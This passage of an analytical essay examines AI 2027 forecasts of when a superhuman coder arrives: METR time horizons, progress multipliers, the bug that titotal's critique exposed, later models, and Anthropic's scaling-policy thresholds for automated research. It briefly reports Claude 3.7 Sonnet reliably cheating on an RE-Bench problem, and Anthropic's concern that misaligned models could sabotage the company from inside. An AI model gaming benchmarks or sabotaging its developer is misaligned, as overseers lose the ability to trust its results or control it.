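- Copies of one AI share blind spots, which slows research down (0.8 to 1 times).

The product is 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and called it "just a guess". They have good reason to doubt the method, because it gave a multiplier of 417 when they extended it to their next milestone, an AI that also matches the best human at choosing experiments. Two estimates based on small surveys of researchers were 26 and 24, and they adopted 25.

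In the timelines forecast, Jurkovic puts the superhuman coder's multiplier at 5.5, with an 80% interval of 2 to 20, and Lifland puts it at 8.5, with an interval of 2.5 to 40. Lifland is therefore an author of both the estimate of 5 and the estimate of 8.5. His figure here is higher partly because of how the medians are calculated. Subtracting 1 from each end of the range, taking the geometric mean and adding the 1 back gives about 5.4 for Jurkovic and 8.6 for Lifland. With this method, allowing for a small chance of a fortyfold speed-up also raises the median.

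These multipliers apply only to progress in algorithms. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that half of AI progress in 2024 came from algorithms and half from growth in computing power, which a superhuman coder would not speed up. On that assumption, a multiplier of 5.5 makes overall AI progress 3.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 8.5 makes it 4.75 times as fast.

Even the lowest of the three central estimates would leave people little time. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that human researchers working alone would probably need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that is also superhuman at choosing experiments. At five times the speed, the same work would take under ten months. In their simulation, where the speed multiplier keeps rising, the median is about four months.

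### Ten years or six weeks

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the superhuman coder's arrival with two models. The simpler one, time-horizon extension, starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and extends METR's trend until it reaches the required horizon. It then adds some months for cost and speed, because an AI's success counts only if it works at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. It also subtracts about a month because companies have better AIs in-house than they have released.

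The two authors disagree widely about the required horizon.

| Forecaster and scale | Required 80% horizon | In working hours | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, real work timed with the best people | 6 months | about 1,000 | 1 week to 12 years |
| Lifland, METR's tasks and baseliners | 10 years | 20,000 | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Jurkovic, METR's tasks and baseliners | 1.5 months | 240 | 16 to 4,000 hours |

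Lifland first considers real work, and reasons that an AI that can fairly consistently do tasks that take people six months should be able to automate large coding projects. He thinks a horizon under a week is very unlikely to be enough.

He then converts six months of real work into METR's units. METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of work in a company, and he guesses that the most important is poor feedback, where the AI gets no signal of whether its work is right. METR's baseliners are also competent but not the best, not always experts in the task, and new to the code. These differences make METR's horizons longer than they would be on a company's own work with its own staff. Some of METR's scoring is harsher than real life, which has the opposite effect. On balance, he raises the requirement to ten years.

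Ten years is therefore a point on METR's scale, and Lifland isn't claiming that an AI must do projects that take a person a decade. Nobody could check such a claim, because the longest task in METR's original suite took 30 hours, and ten years of work, or 20,000 hours, is more than 600 times as long.

The adjustment from six months to ten years is a factor of 20, and no measurement supports that specific number. The closest evidence is the 5- to 18-fold difference in speed between contractors and maintainers, which would account for most of the adjustment if it held for long projects. Lifland doubts it would, because people would have time to learn the code. If he is right, most of the factor of 20 must come from the messiness of real work and the greater skill of a company's best people, and he has no comparable figure for either.

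Jurkovic, who also worked on METR's horizon paper, says the human baseliners themselves have a horizon of only about 90 minutes. This is possible because task lengths are based only on successful attempts, and Kwa and colleagues recorded only 286 successes in 558 human attempts at the longer tasks. Filan gives an extreme example in which only one person in 10,000 can do a set of tasks in an hour, and an AI does 30% of them. The AI is much better than people at these tasks, yet its 50% horizon is below an hour.

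An AI with a horizon of 90 minutes might already outperform people at many coding tasks, and Jurkovic thinks one with a horizon of one month could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. He treats ten years, Lifland's central estimate, as a sensible upper bound.

The point about baseliners is sound, but it shows only that an AI can beat one person working alone on unfamiliar code. A superhuman coder has to match a company's whole engineering staff, who know the code and can ask each other for help. AI companies still employ engineers even though Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was already about three hours in METR's tests. Automating large parts of research with some help is also a lower standard than doing all of the coding, so Jurkovic's reasons apply to a weaker milestone than the one he is forecasting.

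On METR's curve, with the slope used earlier (β = 0.86), an AI that just met Jurkovic's requirement would fail about one in 20 of METR's week-long tasks, and one that just met Lifland's would fail about one in 800. Nobody has tested the curve that far out. Lifland wants an AI to be almost perfect on tidy tasks because he expects it to do much worse on messy ones.

The two requirements are 6.4 doublings apart. At the authors' central doubling time of 4.5 months, an AI would take about 29 months to get from the lower to the higher. Yet the model's median date for a superhuman coder was 2027 for both authors, because both gave substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth, which makes the later doublings shorter.

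### Why 80%

Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that an AI exactly as good as the human staff would need a success rate somewhat below 50%. As at the one-month level, people of the same skill would often fail or take longer than a task's stated length. The forecasters also don't count an AI's success if it was slower or more expensive than a person.

Lifland and Jurkovic require a higher success rate because current AIs have more uneven skills than people. A person who hasn't finished a task in the expected time will often finish it later. They guess that an AI with a 40% success rate would reach only 45 to 50% if it had ten times as long, because many of its failures are on tasks it can't do at all. For AIs like these, they might require 90% or more. They expect a superhuman coder to have more even skills, since it would have to be good at planning and at correcting its own mistakes. They therefore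 lowered the figure to 80%, and they add that this was convenient because METR publishes 80% horizons.

The forecast includes no uncertainty about the 80% success rate, on the grounds that a stricter rate has the same effect as a longer required horizon. On METR's curve, requiring 90% instead multiplies the required 80% horizon by about 2.6, which is 1.4 doublings, or six months at the forecast's central pace. The success rate matters, but much less than whether the required horizon is six weeks or ten years.

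### Adding up the gaps

Lifland gives much more weight to the second model, benchmarks-and-gaps, because it avoids putting every difficulty into one very long horizon. It starts from the date when an AI does about as well as the best humans on five of the seven problems in RE-Bench, METR's set of eight-hour machine-learning problems. The forecasters dropped the other two because models could succeed by luck on one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the other. They extended the trend in the best scores and got a date in 2026.

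The forecasters then list what such an AI would still lack. For each gap, they describe a milestone harder than the one before and estimate how many months it would take to reach it at the 2024 rate of progress.

| Gap | What the AI must newly do | Lifland (80% interval) | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Well-specified projects of roughly 2 to 4 weeks, at 80% reliability | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 | 12.7 |
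| Codebase size | Change over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8 to 45) | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on each other | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 | 13.5 |
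| Anything else | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The first milestone is a much shorter horizon than either author required in the simpler model. The authors chose it as the low end of difficult coding projects and expected the horizon to grow to about six months while the AI closed the other gaps. Their description mentions tasks of about a month, but their range of 8 to 1,000 hours has a geometric midpoint of 89 hours, a little over two working weeks.

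Lifland estimates that crossing this gap would take 18 months. He guesses that an AI at the starting point would succeed on 60% of eight-hour tasks, which he converts to an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. Getting from there to 89 hours takes about five doublings. His range for the doubling time at that stage has a midpoint of three months, so five doublings would take 15 months. His simulation, which also lets the pace change, gives the 18-month estimate.

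The codebase estimate is looser. Lifland treats the larger codebase as a fourfold increase, or two doublings. At three months each, the doublings would take six months, which he halves to three because nothing else about the task is getting harder. For missing feedback, he uses o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to multiply three rough ranges and accepts the result because it "seems roughly right".

Jurkovic's estimate for missing feedback shows how this procedure can distort a forecast. He first estimates the whole gap at 12 to 24 months and expects earlier progress to have closed about half of it, which leaves 6 to 12 months. He then checks METR's data, in which success rates on messier tasks lagged those on tidier ones by 15 months for tasks under an hour and by 7 months for longer tasks. But he enters a range of 0.5 to 18 months, because he thinks the gap might close very quickly. The model uses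 the geometric mean of the two ends as the median, so the low end pulls the median down to 3 months, half the lowest figure his evidence supports.

For cost and speed, Lifland relies on falling prices. Epoch, a research institute, had found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by a median factor of 50 a year. He widens his estimate to a range of about one month to four years, which gives the median of 6.9 months. In a December 2025 note, the authors say this reasoning was mistaken and the same data should have given 0.7 to 1.9 years.

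Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, but the median of the total is somewhat longer because each range extends much further above its median than below it. His range for the starting point is September 2025 to January 2031, and its geometric midpoint, measured in months from April 2025, is late 2026. Adding 42.5 months gives spring 2030. The model's median in April 2025 was December 2028, more than a year earlier, because in the model AI speeds up research more and more as the gaps close, until the multiplier reaches 8.5.

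### What rests on data

The forecast's starting points, including the 15-minute horizon, the RE-Bench scores and the price trends, come from measurements. The doubling time is a judgement based on data. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months after weighing METR estimates of 7 months for the whole period since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on another set of coding problems.

The required horizon, the 80% success rate, most of the gap sizes and the progress multipliers come mainly from intuition. The authors often say so, with phrases such as "feels about right". In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Lifland says in his interview with Filan that people "disagree wildly" about the capability a superhuman coder needs, and he names this as one of the two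 biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons.

The doubling time adds more uncertainty about the date than the required horizon does. If horizons double at a steady rate from 15 minutes, an AI would meet a one-month requirement, the low end of Lifland's range, after 3.5 years and a 1,200-year requirement, the high end, after 8.7 years. A forecaster who is very unsure about the requirement can therefore still get a usable range of dates. If the requirement stays at ten years and the doubling time varies over the forecast's range of 2.5 to 9 months, the wait is 3.4 to 12.2 years.

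A warning level, by contrast, has to be set at a particular horizon. Lifland's estimate of the horizon on METR's chart that would mean a superhuman coder had arrived spans a factor of 14,400, and Jurkovic's spans a factor of 250. A company or a regulator can't use ranges this wide to decide when to act, although the lower ends, 16 hours for Jurkovic and a month for Lifland, could serve as points below which each thinks a superhuman coder unlikely.

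### The dates, and why FutureSearch's are later

The forecasters published their medians in April 2025. Lifland revised both of his model-based medians in May, mostly to allow for diminishing returns to research. The forecasts in the last row also account for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics.

| Forecast of a superhuman coder (median, 80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
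|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | | |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | | |
| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

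A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found the scenario's title odd because none of the all-things-considered medians was 2027. The reply was that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's most likely year. The medians are later than that because the distributions have long tails of late dates.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, used the same benchmarks-and-gaps model as the other two forecasters and roughly agreed with them about when AIs would match the best humans on RE-Bench. It predicted a later date for a superhuman coder because its median estimates for closing the remaining gaps add up to 74.6 months, about 37 more than the average of the other two totals. FutureSearch expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner than the other two forecasters did, so the extra months come from the other gaps.

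The largest disagreement is about missing feedback, which accounts for nearly 14 of the 37 months. Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, calls it FutureSearch's biggest crux. Developers train AI on signals such as human ratings or automatic tests, and a six-month project offers few of these. He argues that if researchers need six months to produce an example of such a project or to check the AI's attempt, building an AI that can do one can hardly take much less than six months. Lifland expects the problem to be smaller, because even a long project with good feedback contains many steps without any, so an AI that can do the project must have learned to handle those steps.

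Schwarz's argument is strongest if an AI has to train on whole six-month projects. Developers could avoid much of the delay by checking many projects in parallel, or by training on shorter tasks if the skill carries over to longer ones. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it does, and neither had direct evidence in 2025. In METR's November 2026 tests, the models failed to design useful AI evaluations. This weakly supports FutureSearch's view, but it is only one task, and it is closer to choosing research than to coding.

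The other differences are smaller. FutureSearch doubted that the trend from small code changes would extend to very large codebases, which might require new training data. It expected prices to fall about tenfold a year rather than fiftyfold. It also allowed more time for unlisted problems. Schwarz thinks the most likely one is communication among agents, which must agree on an approach and divide the work.

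FutureSearch added about a year for possible events outside the model, such as government intervention, a setback at a leading company, or companies not making superhuman coders their priority. Any of these would delay a superhuman coder without changing the horizon it needs. On companies' priorities, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, point out that OpenAI was then talking more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI.

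## Objections to the AI 2027 figures, and the automated coder that replaced them

Lifland and Jurkovic required very different time horizons but both arrived at 2027, in large part because of the growth curve they assumed. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the required horizon barely affects the date.

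### Why the curve can matter more than the required horizon

Suppose the first doubling takes t₁ months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before it. Then n doublings take

t₁ + t₁d + t₁d² + … = t₁(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d) months.

If d is 1, every doubling takes the same time and the total is n × t₁. If d is below 1, the total stays below t₁/(1 − d), however many doublings there are.

The forecast starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Besides the steady curve and the accelerating one, it gives a 10% probability to a slowing curve, on which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last.

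| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady (d = 1) | Accelerating (d = 0.9) | Slowing (d = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | 42 months | 28 months | 64 months |
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months | 71 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months | 14 years |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months | 30 years |
| Any finite length | | no limit | under 45 months | no limit |

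On the steady curve, the superhuman coder would arrive more than two years later under Lifland's requirement than under Jurkovic's. On the accelerating curve, the difference is eight months, and an AI would pass every finite horizon by the end of 2028.

The curve also determines how much warning a level gives. If a company takes precautions when its AI reaches a one-month horizon, it has 31 months before the AI reaches a ten-year horizon on the steady curve, and nine months on the accelerating one.

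The full model gives earlier dates than the table because it also assumes that AI speeds up AI research. With Lifland's median parameters, it gives January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the steady one. The table's figures, plus about three months for cost, speed and release delays, would give mid-2028 and mid-2031. The assumed speedup therefore brings the date forward by about a year and a half on the accelerating curve and nearly three years on the steady one. The part of the model that handles this speedup contained an error.

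### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines models. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gave its full answer that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

One of titotal's objections was that the accelerating curve reaches infinity at the same date whatever the starting horizon. The limit t₁/(1 − d) depends only on the first doubling time and the ratio between successive doubling times, so an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would still reach infinity within 45 months. The AI Futures Project replies that if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a shorter starting horizon must also start with a longer doubling time. By this rule, an AI at 15 nanoseconds would be 36 doublings behind, and its first doubling would take about 16 years.

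That answers the nanosecond example. But the curve is just as insensitive at the other end, where raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 years adds only four months. Anyone who accepts the curve has to accept this too, so the dispute is about whether there are good reasons to expect such a curve.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past badly. The main cause was a bug in how the code calculated the progress multiplier. With Lifland's figures, the multiplier rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5, and this would have given a multiplier of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole multiplier and got 3.06. Since the model attributes half of AI progress to computing power, overall progress at that point ran at twice the 2024 rate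 instead of 1.4 times.

The error is easier to see when the model is run backwards, because the faulty formula soon gives multipliers below 1, which would mean that earlier AI tools made research slower than having no AI at all. The intended formula never gives a multiplier below 1. The authors hadn't checked the model against past horizons before publishing it.

Fixing the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. That fix, the May 2025 revisions and other fixes, many suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project paid each critic $500. It says that corrections of this size are normal in a young field, and the new median is well within Lifland's original 80% interval of 2025 to 2039. Still,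 the median moved by more than two years mainly because people checked the model, rather than because they learned anything new about AI.

The authors also withdrew one argument for acceleration. They had noted that companies seemed to be releasing models sooner after training them, with a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 and about one month for xAI's Grok 3. They took this as a sign that the true trend was steeper than the public one. But if the older models were finished long before their release, the same progress took longer than the release dates suggest, so the true trend was flatter.

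### How little the past data settles

titotal's broader point was that many different curves fit METR's data and lead to very different futures. The AI Futures Project agrees.

By a rough calculation, neither curve matches past growth. The 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in early 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which is 10.6 doublings in six years. Counting back from a doubling time of 4.5 months, those doublings would take four years on the steady curve and more than seven and a half on the accelerating one. The actual six years is about halfway between. A curve on which each doubling takes 6 or 7% less time than the last would fit, and would make the horizon infinite around the end of 2030 instead of 2028. This calculation depends heavily on the oldest models, to which the project gives little weight because METR measured them mostly on tasks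 lasting seconds.

Later results don't settle whether growth is accelerating, either. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, measured in March 2026, was 3 hours 6 minutes, which is 3.6 doublings above 15 minutes. That growth took about 13 months. The accelerating curve gives 14 months and the steady curve 16, so the accelerating curve fits slightly better. But a steady doubling time of 3.6 months fits as well as either. Although it differs from the accelerating curve by only about a month on the data so far, it would reach the ten-year horizon Lifland requires 59 months from the start rather than 37.

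titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little behind it. Lifland replies that some decisions depend on a forecast whether or not anyone writes it down. A person choosing whether to go to law school is already assuming something about how soon AI will change the value of the degree, and he thinks a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Both recommend plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. A warning level could be part of such a plan, since it doesn't have to come with a date, but whoever sets it must still guess how long the precautions will take and whether there will be time for them.

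### Reasons to expect acceleration

The AI Futures Project now thinks it should have given accelerating growth more than 45%. It relies mainly on two conceptual arguments.

One argument, from Kwa and colleagues, concerns infinite horizons, which steady doubling would never reach. The forecasters allow an AI only as much time as a person would need, so it gets more time on longer tasks. A very capable AI might therefore do better on long tasks than on short ones. Alternatively, its success rate might fall as tasks get longer but level off above 80%. In both cases the 80% horizon is infinite. The project considers these outcomes much more likely than a success rate that eventually drops below 80%.

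Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about human coders sped up 100 times. In the time allowed for one attempt, they could make 100. If each attempt were independent and had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. But coders who fail because they lack some idea may fail all 100 times. They must also be able to tell which attempt worked, and they often can't on long projects with poor feedback.

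In April 2025 the forecasters themselves doubted the infinite-horizon argument. METR grades an AI on its absolute success rate, not on whether it beats people, and people's success rates also fall as tasks get longer. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that growth must accelerate at some point on the way to an infinite horizon, which could be after the horizon passes a month or even ten years. The project admits that growth could stay nearly steady until shortly before the end, though it thinks this unlikely.

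The other argument does imply where the curve bends. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that the step from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. To do a long project, a person breaks it into parts, tries one, notices mistakes and revises the plan, then does the same within each part. Someone who can manage this for a month already has most of the skills needed for two months. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on specialized knowledge, which carries over less well between tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling from one month takes about 63% as long as the doubling from one day.

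This seems plausible for people, but the forecasters noted that AIs had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. They added that growth might slow because AI might need a lot of training on tasks of each new length. Schwarz's argument about six-month projects, which take so long to produce and check, is another reason growth might slow. The argument for acceleration therefore assumes that planning skills learned on shorter tasks carry over to longer ones, and evidence from tasks of a few hours can't show that they do.

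Lifland tried to quantify his intuition without looking at what the numbers would imply for the model. He estimated that going from a one-week to a four-week horizon would be about two thirds as hard as going from one hour to four hours, which implies that each doubling is about 0.93 times as hard as the one before. He estimated that going from one year to four years would be only about an eighth as hard as going from one week to four weeks, which implies a ratio of about 0.7. No single ratio fits both estimates, and a ratio of 0.7 from the outset would have taken the horizon from 15 minutes to infinity in 15 months, so he settled on 0.92 for the next model.

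He expects substantial acceleration to begin when task horizons are between weeks and months long. If he is right, METR's one-month level falls in the range where the doubling time stops being a good guide to how much time is left.

The recent speed-up in METR's trend is weaker evidence, and the project no longer relies on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project and used to work at OpenAI, pointed out in December 2025 that progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to accelerate in this way. He thought the more likely cause was a large expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. Companies couldn't keep expanding it at that pace, so he expected growth to slow within a year or two. METR's latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet.

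### The automated coder

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts an automated coder. This is an AI that, working alone, would be as productive as all of a company's human coders working without AI. Under the project's later wording, a company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

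The automated coder is a much lower bar than the superhuman coder, because it only has to match the company's existing staff rather than many faster copies of them. A date for the automated coder is therefore not a revised date for the superhuman coder. Engineers could also still be useful under the later wording, since a company might rather lose its engineers than its AI and still benefit a great deal from having them check the AI's work.

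The new model still extrapolates METR's trend to a required horizon, but it measures the distance in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The ratio d now measures how much the effective compute needed to double the horizon falls from one doubling to the next. If growth in chips or staff slows, the horizon grows more slowly, even if each doubling is getting easier.

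With Lifland's median parameters, the new model's date for the superhuman coder is December 2031, five years later than the old model's date on the accelerating curve. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone, because the old model contained the bug and ignored diminishing returns to research. One more year comes from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and another from counting the computing power that experiments need. The last year comes from new parameter estimates. Slower growth in 80% horizons than Lifland had expected accounts for about 0.6 years of it, so new measurements of AI explain little of the five-year change.

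The forecast still depends heavily on the assumed growth curve. With Kokotajlo's other parameters unchanged, assuming steady growth delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Steady growth at the recent doubling time of about four months gives 2030.

### A model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's horizon paper, considers this sensitivity a reason to drop time horizons from such forecasts. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he notes that changing the ratio alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the ratio well.

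His alternative has eight parameters instead of 33. It tracks f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v(log E − log E₅₀))

Here E is the effective compute of the best AI, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR fits to its task results. People do the tasks that remain after a share f is automated, so the same human labour completes 1/(1 − f) times as much work, or 100 times as much at 99% automation. Kwa assumes steady progress where he can and keeps f below 100%. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

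The model doesn't assume a required horizon, but it depends on a very uncertain estimate of how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa guesses that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes between about a thousand and 240 million times as much. He wrote the model up in about 15 hours and puts little weight on the exact year.

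Its advantage is that people can study its main inputs directly. Kwa guesses that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and controlled experiments or records of real use could narrow that range. No one can directly measure how long a horizon an AI needs to replace a coding staff, because no such AI exists yet. Kokotajlo agrees in part. If good measurements went back far enough, he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up coders than how long its task horizon is.

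### The 2026 revisions

Three months after publishing the new model, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, although in December he had put his overall median at mid-2032.

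The reasons were partly METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 and results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The forecasters also shortened their estimate of the doubling time from 5.5–6 months in December to 4–4.5 months, and Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one. The model uses 80% horizons, so one year presumably means 2,000 working hours at 80% success. If 50% horizons remain about five times as long as 80% horizons, the same AI would have a 50% horizon of about five years, or 60 times METR's one-month level.

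Dividing the requirement by three probably explains the smaller part of the change in his median, which moved by about 18 months. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each. On an accelerating curve it saves nearer three months, because the doublings it removes are the late, short ones. By the same rough arithmetic, the shorter doubling time accounts for 11 to 16 months.

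Kokotajlo's median date of mid-2028 still depends on horizon growth accelerating. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 9.3 doublings short of 2,000 hours. At a steady four months per doubling, horizons would reach 2,000 hours in spring 2029. If each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, they would reach it in mid-2028. Without acceleration, they would have to double about every three months to reach it by then.

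## Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic attaches consequences to its warning levels, whereas nobody had to do anything differently when Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI, names levels of ability, called capability thresholds, at which the company plans to have stronger safeguards. Anthropic has reworded the threshold for automated AI research several times since 2023, and in November 2026 it declared that it had met the current version.

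That version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has been in force since July and ends with a log of earlier changes. The table gives the main wordings. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a group of safeguards.

| Version | What would meet the threshold | What Anthropic would then do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation, tested with tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | Apply ASL-3 safeguards, or pause |
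| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Train or deploy such a model only with adequate safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | For the first, make a written case about misalignment; for the second, go beyond ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Carry out planned work on security, monitoring and alignment, and publish reports with outside review |
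| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace the entire research staff, or "double the rate of progress" compared with no AI help | As in 3.0 |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest extended rate seen before AI contributed much | As in 3.0 |

### The 2-to-8-hour checkpoint

The 2023 threshold concerned an AI's ability to keep itself running, copy itself and adapt without human help, rather than its ability to do research. Anthropic tested for this with "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", according to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). A model that met the threshold would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

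In October 2024 Anthropic withdrew this trigger. It said it had wanted a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought abilities at the level it had first set called for ASL-3. The threshold became a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards.

No model had reached Anthropic's original trigger when the company changed it. OpenAI's o1, released two months later, had a 50% horizon of only 39 minutes. Recent models have much longer horizons, at least on METR's tasks. On METR's curve, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours succeeds on about 86% of two-hour tasks and 64% of eight-hour tasks. If Anthropic had kept the original trigger, recent models would probably have set it off by now on autonomy alone.

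This is the closest thing in the policy's history to METR's one-month level, and it is a bad precedent for setting levels in hours. Anthropic picked the length before it had a clear account of the danger, and when it thought harder about the danger, nothing supported the length.

### One threshold becomes two

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold that a model could meet in either of two ways. It could do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, who does all their work through a computer, or it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which is the growth of effective compute.

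Joining the threshold's two conditions with "or" was sensible, because either can be met without the other. An AI might replace junior researchers while a shortage of chips for experiments keeps progress slow. Another might make the whole staff much faster without being able to replace anyone. Anthropic set the threshold because it believed such capabilities could bring rapid, unpredictable advances in AI and outpace the company's ability to evaluate and address new risks. It also hoped the threshold would give early warning that AI could automate research in other fields.

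In March 2025 Anthropic set separate thresholds for automating entry-level research work (AI R&D-4) and dramatically accelerating scaling (AI R&D-5). If a model crossed AI R&D-4, the company would have to write an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. The main danger at this level was sabotage. Anthropic explained in a note to a later version that the threats generally depended on AI systems acting against the company from inside, not on anyone stealing the model.

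The objection to the split is that Anthropic raised a threshold as its models approached it. Under the 2024 wording, an AI would have met the threshold either by being able to do a junior researcher's job or by doubling the pace of progress. After the split, dramatic acceleration fell under a higher level with stricter safeguards, while the ability to do a junior researcher's job, which an AI would probably gain first, required weaker ones.

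Anthropic described the change as a minor clarification, and there is a reasonable case for it, since the two dangers need different precautions. Monitoring and evidence about the model's goals help against sabotage, while a model that greatly speeds up research is also worth stealing, so it needs much better security. But in the same update, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It argued that thresholds don't fall naturally into discrete levels. That may be true, but the commitment was one of the few things that would have stopped the company from choosing a level after seeing how its models performed.

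On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the entry-level threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which dropped the entry-level threshold. In April, Anthropic again defined a threshold in terms of human work, this time the work of its whole research staff.

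Anthropic began doing what it required of itself at the threshold before the threshold was reached. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 also has a separate threshold that doesn't depend on whether an AI could do anyone's job. It covers AI systems that are so widely relied on, and have such access, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results.

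That addresses most of the worry about safeguards. The loss of a warning is harder to excuse, because the policy no longer requires Anthropic to say whether Claude can do a junior researcher's job, a finding that people outside the company would understand.

### Turning a job into tests

Anthropic has had to use sample tasks and the opinions of its staff to judge whether a model can do "the work of an entry-level researcher," because nobody can test that directly.

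Version 1.0 relied on tests specified in advance. In 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to argue that a model was still sufficiently far from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or give a warning too early. Tests can still show that a model can't do a researcher's job, if it fails most eight-hour research problems. But a model that passes may still be unable to do the job, which also includes learning a project's history, deciding what to work on and noticing when a result is too good to be true. Once models start to pass the tests, the company therefore has to rely on judgement, as it was doing for AI R&D-4 by February 2026.

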